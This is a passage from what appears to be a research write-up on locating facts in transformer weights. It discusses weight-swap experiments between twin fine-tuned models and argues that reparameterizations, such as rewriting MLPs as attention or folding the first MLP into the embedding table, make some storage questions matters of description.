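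Their main comparison covered only one matrix per model (an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B), so it doesn't show which layers hold more facts. They also propose comparing a model's pieces before and after fine-tuning, but haven't tried it. This would suit the twin experiment well, because researchers could swap only the pieces that changed when twin A learned set A, rather than swapping whole groups of weights.

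### When the difference is only in the description

Swaps can show which weights a fact depends on in the model as built. But MLP neurons can be rewritten as attention heads, so no test of the outputs can show whether the "real" store is an MLP or attention.

Similarly, doubling a head's value weights and halving its output weights leaves the OV matrix unchanged, so there is no definite answer to how much of a fact is in the value weights of a single model. The question is more meaningful for twins trained from one checkpoint, because we can check which weights changed during training.

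The line between embeddings and MLPs can be just as arbitrary. In some designs, the first MLP reads the token's embedding before attention has added anything. Its output then depends only on the token, so we could calculate it for every token in advance and store the results in a larger embedding table. The model would work exactly as before, but facts that had been in the MLP would now be in the table.

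Whether MLPs look up a fact or calculate it may also be a matter of description. Both descriptions predict that copying the MLPs transfers the facts about the invented people. Their predictions differ only when the answers follow a rule, as in addition. These facts are random, so copying them can't show which description is right.
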